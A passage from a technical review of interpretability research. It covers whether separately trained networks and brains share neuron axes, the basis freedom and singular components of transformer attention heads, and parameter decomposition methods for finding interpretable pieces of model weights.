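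Brown and colleagues found that larger networks also learn different neurons. They trained pairs of image networks from different random starts, matched their neurons one to one as well as possible, and measured how strongly the matched neurons were correlated. The match hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest width, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

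Several groups had already found that averaging the weights of two wide networks does little harm to performance if the neurons of one are first reordered to match the other's. This suggested that the two networks had learned the same neurons in a different order. Brown and colleagues saw the same effect, but they also found that averaging a trained network with a random one does less harm as width increases. Wide networks tolerate noise better, so good performance after averaging is weak evidence that two networks learned the same neurons.

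Separately trained networks have something in common at the level of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels (groups of units that apply the same filter at different positions), the joined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. When the connection could mix channels freely, it lost almost nothing. The two networks therefore contained similar information, much of it in similar channels, but divided some features among their channels differently.

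When Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of the frozen first two blocks of an existing one, neurons in the two networks' later blocks matched much better than they do in networks trained separately. This held for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The early blocks appear to set the axes of the stream that runs through all the blocks, and the later blocks then use those axes.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect agreement in some cases. *Contravariance* is the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if a linear map relates two networks' activity on both sides of a nonlinear layer, their individual neurons can be forced to match there. The reason resembles the earlier argument about which matrices pass through an activation function. For networks with no spare capacity,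 the paper derives agreement in each layer from agreement in the next, working backwards through the network.

Theiss and colleagues object that the principle need not apply to networks with spare neurons. If engineers build larger networks for harder tasks, the number of ways to implement a solution may not fall. The two positions are compatible because the theorem assumes minimal networks. But the networks people use are rarely minimal. Agreement between neurons in these networks would need another explanation, such as a preference for small weights.

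In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular axes help performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. In every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the difference grew with depth. However, their measure of alignment depends on the information in the whole layer as well as on its individual neurons. Pushing a network away from a successful reference may have damaged that information, so the result does not isolate the effect of the axes.

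### Shared axes in brains and language models

Similarity matrices cannot detect a rotation, so *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared the axes themselves across people and across networks trained on images or sounds. The study found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. The axes also had advantages, including fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study in 2026.

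The finding is compatible with that of Brown and colleagues, because neurons in two networks can match poorly overall and still match better than random mixtures of those neurons do. Brown and colleagues found that two networks do not have nearly the same neurons, whereas Khosla and colleagues tested whether the original axes match better than rotated ones.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the same test to 12 language models from six families. They examined the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates. For each coordinate of one model, they used part of a set of 627 sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate in another model, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. They repeated this after rotating one model's axes at random.

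The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of the same model trained from different random starts had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by a similar amount.

Most of the correlation remains after rotation, so it reflects information that the models share regardless of axes. The correlation of 0.27 in the original axes accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in a coordinate, and the 0.25 after rotation accounts for about 6 percent, so the original axes add about one percentage point. This small average gain could come from a slight effect in every coordinate or a strong effect in a few, and the difference matters to anyone trying to interpret a particular coordinate.

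The consistency across pairs is good evidence that the effect is real, but it is less independent than it looks. Every pair includes the same reference model, Pythia-160M. The reported p-value of 0.0005 is the smallest that the test can give for 12 pairs, and it shows only that the difference had the same sign each time. Other comparisons in the study do not rely on this reference, and they point the same way:

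| What the coordinates were matched to | Original axes minus rotated axes | Models with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| brain responses to sentences, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| brain responses to sentences, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| correct word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| correct categories (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
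| sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

In the brain comparison, rotation lowered the correlation by 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in the other. The correlations were only 0.065 and 0.071 before rotation, so the drops were about 0.01 and 0.02 in absolute terms.

Training seems to produce most of the difference. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes from their random starting weights. The advantage of the original axes was indistinguishable from zero at the start (0.003) and averaged 0.014 at the end, with the largest increase late in training. Like earlier researchers, they suggest Adam as a possible cause. Adam might make each coordinate depend mainly on a few neurons from the layers that do have activation functions, and so pass on any similarities between those neurons, but they have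 not tested this.

They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match and evaluated it on held-out data. This rotation matched much better than the original axes for every model and target, although the margin was smaller for brain data. In the vision and hearing networks that Khosla and colleagues studied, the original axes came much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because a language model must use the same coordinates for many kinds of information at once, from grammar to meaning.

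A single rotation fitted to all 16 language tasks together did about as well as a separate one for each task. So although fitting a rotation to its target gives it an advantage, the residual stream does have axes that suit many linguistic features better than its own coordinates do. Finding those axes requires looking at the whole population of units.

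## Do singular components explain the linear parts of transformers?

Every attention head in a transformer contains two products of weight matrices, with no activation function between the matrices in each product. The coordinates inside the head are therefore as arbitrary as the hidden units of a linear network, but each product, like any matrix, has singular components. Experiments on language models show that a small share of these components can account for a behaviour. However, a matrix has no more components than its rank, and the components don't depend on how the rest of the network uses their output. A newer approach, parameter decomposition, instead searches for pieces of the weights that matter on only a few inputs.

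### Two linear networks in each head

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. From the residual stream's vector x_i at position i, it computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. Apart from a fixed scale factor, the score that decides how strongly position i draws on position j is

(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j.

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights a_ij that add up to 1. The head then adds

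a_i1 (W_O W_V) x_1 + a_i2 (W_O W_V) x_2 + ...

to the stream at position i. The value-output product W_O W_V is a two-layer linear network whose hidden layer is the value vector. The query-key product W_Q^T W_K has the same form, although the vectors on its two sides come from different positions. The product that LoRA adds to a model's weights is another such network. If its inner dimension is 8, it has at most eight singular components. Several fine-tuning methods use the singular value decomposition, as *Talking Heads* (2024) notes.

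As in any two-layer linear network, replacing W_V by G W_V and W_O by W_O G^-1 preserves the value-output product. The attention weights do not interfere, because each one multiplies all the coordinates of a value vector by the same number. Replacing W_Q by G W_Q and W_K by (G^-1)^T W_K preserves the query-key product, since

(G W_Q)^T (G^-1)^T W_K = W_Q^T G^T (G^-1)^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

Each product in each head can have its own G. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with 64 coordinates each, so the choices of G have about 1.2 million degrees of freedom in total. The model's behaviour therefore does not determine what key coordinate 17 of a given head responds to, although Adam may treat the coordinates differently during training.

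The singular components of the separate matrices do depend on G. In factorisation A of the worked example, the second matrix is the identity, whose components are arbitrary. In factorisation C, which has the same product, the second matrix has strengths √3 and 1. The results of decomposing W_O alone therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of value coordinates. The two matrices of an MLP block (the part of each layer with an activation function) do not have this problem, because with the activation function between them, almost every change of basis there would change the block's output.

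### Position encoding and normalisation

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, which leaves the freedom inside each head intact. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to position, at a different rate for each pair. For two positions a distance t apart, the score becomes x_i^T W_Q^T R_t W_K x_j, where R_t is the resulting rotation.

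A change of basis must now preserve W_Q^T R_t W_K at every distance, so in general G must commute with every R_t. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, G can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 64 rotated coordinates, this reduces the free dimensions from 4,096 to 64. Each pair of query coordinates then has a fixed role, but the individual coordinates within it do not. The query-key product also varies with distance, so the singular components of W_Q^T W_K describe only the scores at distance zero. The value and output matrices still allow any invertible change of basis.

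Normalisation limits how the residual stream can be transformed without changing the model's function. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the stream's vector by its root-mean-square size before each block reads it. Stretching some of the vector's axes changes this size, but rotating the vector does not. With RMSNorm, the whole stream can therefore be rotated without changing the model's function, according to an earlier theorem used in *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026). LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies them by learned scales, so this rotational symmetry is exact only after suitable changes to the neighbouring matrices. In a small untrained transformer, Gong and colleagues found that LayerNorm broke the symmetry only slightly, while giving each matrix its own rotation instead of a shared one changed the predictions much more.

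Normalisation therefore gives the stream's coordinates the common measure of length that the decomposition requires. But the choice of measure is not entirely settled, because including the learned scales in a weight matrix changes its singular components.

### Reading directions as words

The simplest way to interpret a singular direction is to see which tokens (words or parts of words) it favours. Beren Millidge and Sid Black popularised this method in 2022, when they multiplied singular vectors of GPT-2's weights by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) says this kind of work showed that the vectors often correspond to interpretable clusters of tokens and can be edited.

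A list of top tokens shows what a direction would promote if it went straight to the output, but later layers may use the direction quite differently. Manvi and Tajreen tested this in the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B by adding directions to the residual stream and comparing the actual changes in token scores with those predicted from the unembedding. For directions from the MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, and about 0.91 in the last. In this model, token lists are therefore a good guide to the effects of MLP directions in the last layer, but almost no guide in the first six.

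Their directions came from a variant that cuts a matrix into blocks of columns and decomposes each block separately. They argue that this finds more useful directions than decomposing the whole matrix, because each direction carries a larger share of the matrix's actual output. In one attention output matrix, a direction's share exceeded that of a random direction by an average of 0.38 for the blocks and 0.10 for the whole matrix.

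This comparison is less favourable to the blocks than it looks. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 1. With eight directions, the default number for this matrix, the average share can be at most 0.125. Their average of 0.10 means that together they capture about 80 percent of the output. Directions from different blocks can capture the same part of the output, and with an average share of 0.38 they must overlap heavily.

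### Tests that intervene in the model

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether a few singular directions are enough for GPT-2 Small to perform a task. They decomposed the query-key and value-output products of every head and both matrices of every MLP block, including the biases. They then trained a mask that gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1, with penalties for large weights and for changes in the model's predictions. In the value-output and MLP matrices, a weight of 0 replaced a direction's activity with its activity on an altered prompt that called for a different answer.

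One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. The others were to continue a text with a larger number and to choose the right pronoun.

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 91% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Larger number | 95% | – | – | 0.33 |
| Right pronoun | 97% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

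The masked model stayed close to the original on pronouns, but the score of 0.33 for numbers hardly supports the claim that pruning had minimal impact on that task. The learned masks preserved the model's predictions better than keeping only the strongest components did, so a component's strength is a poor measure of its importance for a task.

Ahmad and colleagues also interpreted directions within a head that helps with the name task. One had an average activity of 3.5 on names and −4.4 on words for actions, and another responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token as to any other. They based these interpretations on activity in example sentences. For pronouns, they also changed the activity along a single direction, which switched the model's choice between "he" and "she" every time. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but the model may normally use other directions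 too. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions are the model's own subroutines. Training the same masks in rotated bases would help test this assumption.

Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) calculates how much each singular component of an MLP matrix directly contributes to a prediction, without training masks. It treats each component as a detector of input patterns paired with an output direction. On GPT-2 models, this was orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network.

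In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rank components by their contribution to a chosen token and report that a few of the top ones can recover the prediction of that token. Because the ranking depends on the chosen token, this is weaker evidence than finding that a component plays the same role in many texts.

### When features match singular directions

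A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of the text. Singular directions are perpendicular to each other, so several features can match them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates why features might match singular directions.

In one experiment, a small model learned to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while one attention head learned to respond to a particular pair of features, one in the query position and the other in the key position. After training, the query-key product had a single large singular component, whose two directions matched the pair. The remaining features had become perpendicular to both directions. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs that the head had to recognise matched singular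 directions.

Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for one pair when the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when the features overlap only a little. They also prove that a penalty on interference between features favours perpendicular features when the head is fixed. These results concern one head, but in a real transformer many heads read the same stream, and features that suit one head may not suit another.

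Franco and colleagues split each attention score in trained language models into contributions from the singular components. Each contribution is the product of the component's strength, the amount of its first direction in the query position's vector, and the amount of its second direction in the key position's vector. If the query-key product is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and both positions hold the vector (3, −2), the score is 14, of which the component of strength 3 contributes only 1.5 and the component of strength 1 contributes 12.5.

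In the Pythia-160M heads that take part in the name task, one to four components were typically enough to account for how far a position's score exceeded the average of the others. The largest contributions often came from some of the weakest components. This concentration in a few components developed during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions. The control rules out low rank as the explanation. But rotating the directions also changes the product itself, so the control does not show that singular components describe a head more simply than other ways of splitting the same product. The study also did not directly examine what the components represent in Pythia.

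There is other evidence against discarding weak components. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with random matrices, and found signs of learning among both the largest and the smallest singular values. It also found that wherever the singular values departed from the random pattern, their singular directions overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activity.

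### What singular components miss

The query-key product of a head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 singular components, even if the head responds to hundreds of patterns. In a smaller example, a matrix has three inputs, only one of which is active at a time, and writes them to a two-dimensional stream along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The matrix performs three separate operations but has rank two, so it has only two singular components. Both have strength 1.22, so their directions are arbitrary. If we choose them to write along the two axes, the second and third inputs each need both components. Splitting the matrix by columns instead gives three rank-one pieces, and each input needs only one.

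Singular components also usually read from and write to nearly every coordinate. Yan and colleagues instead approximate each matrix by a product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit has few connections. They report that, for the same accuracy in replacing the original weights, this method needed less than 1 percent of the data that trained alternatives used, and generally fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour. Exact factorisations without sparsity did not give the same advantage. But the result depends on the axes that training happened to produce, because rotating the residual stream would destroy the sparsity without changing the model's function.

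A more basic problem is that a matrix's decomposition doesn't reflect later nonlinear steps. It may take two components together to push a neuron past its threshold, in which case removing either has the same effect as removing both. Another component may be strong but have no effect because the neurons that receive it are inactive.

### Choosing pieces by when they matter

Parameter decomposition uses the whole network's behaviour to choose components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version. That version looked for components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on each input and each as simple as possible, meaning low in rank and spanning few layers. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, kept a preset number of them, and trained them to reproduce the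 network's output.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But every component was as large as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced these large components with rank-one pieces of individual matrices. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank. For each input, a small trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 is always kept in full, while one with g = 0 may be kept, reduced or removed. A penalty pushes g towards zero, so a piece keeps a high g only if removing it would change the output. The method recovered the mechanisms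 in the earlier toy models and in two harder ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Random reductions can miss a harmful combination, so the new version, VPD, searches for the reductions that damage the output most. Its pieces in the attention layers often spanned several heads, so decomposing each head separately could not have found them. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

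VPD has been difficult to scale further. When Yan and colleagues used it to replace single matrices in larger models, it did not reproduce the original predictions accurately enough to include in their main comparison. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found a similar weakness and proposed a method that ties each piece to a feature in the model's activity. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. For the GPT-2 matrix, they used 24,576 pieces, 32 times its maximum rank, with an average of 32 active per token.

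To measure how interpretable the pieces were, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four examples that activated one piece and a fifth that belonged to another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On the Gemma-2-2B matrix, it succeeded 62 percent of the time for their pieces and 20 percent for VPD's, no better than guessing. Their pieces also overlapped much less in the tokens that activated them. However, both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, and VPD's best results are for decomposing a whole network at once. Cao and colleagues also drop the requirement that the pieces add up to the weights. Their pieces need only reproduce the matrix's output on typical text, so they may reveal less about how the matrix would treat unusual inputs.

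### Would another run find the same pieces?

Whether the pieces are unique depends on the data. In the earlier example, the matrix has three inputs and only one is active at a time. Suppose each input may use only one piece. The output must then be the same whether or not the other pieces are present, so those pieces must contribute nothing on that input. Each piece therefore responds to a single input and outputs that input's column of the matrix. Every run that meets these conditions exactly produces the same three pieces, though their order may vary.

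Now suppose the matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and the two inputs are independent Gaussians. Nearly every input then needs both pieces, however we split the matrix in two. The pieces of Network A and Network B are equally good, and so are infinitely many others. Requiring few pieces per input identifies the pieces only if the network's operations are active on different inputs, so it can't identify them in a linear network trained on Gaussian data.

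Real networks lie between these cases, and training meets the conditions only approximately. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that the three aims of parameter decomposition can conflict, so the result also depends on how strongly each is emphasized. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow many decompositions, so they use the model's activity to narrow the choice.

The arbitrary choice of coordinates inside an attention head affects this method less than it affects a singular value decomposition of W_Q alone. A change of basis G multiplies each query piece's write vector by G but doesn't change its read vector or the inputs on which the piece matters. If repeated runs on one network produce the same read vectors, the method is stable for that network. Separately trained networks may still have different pieces, even if they compute nearly the same function.
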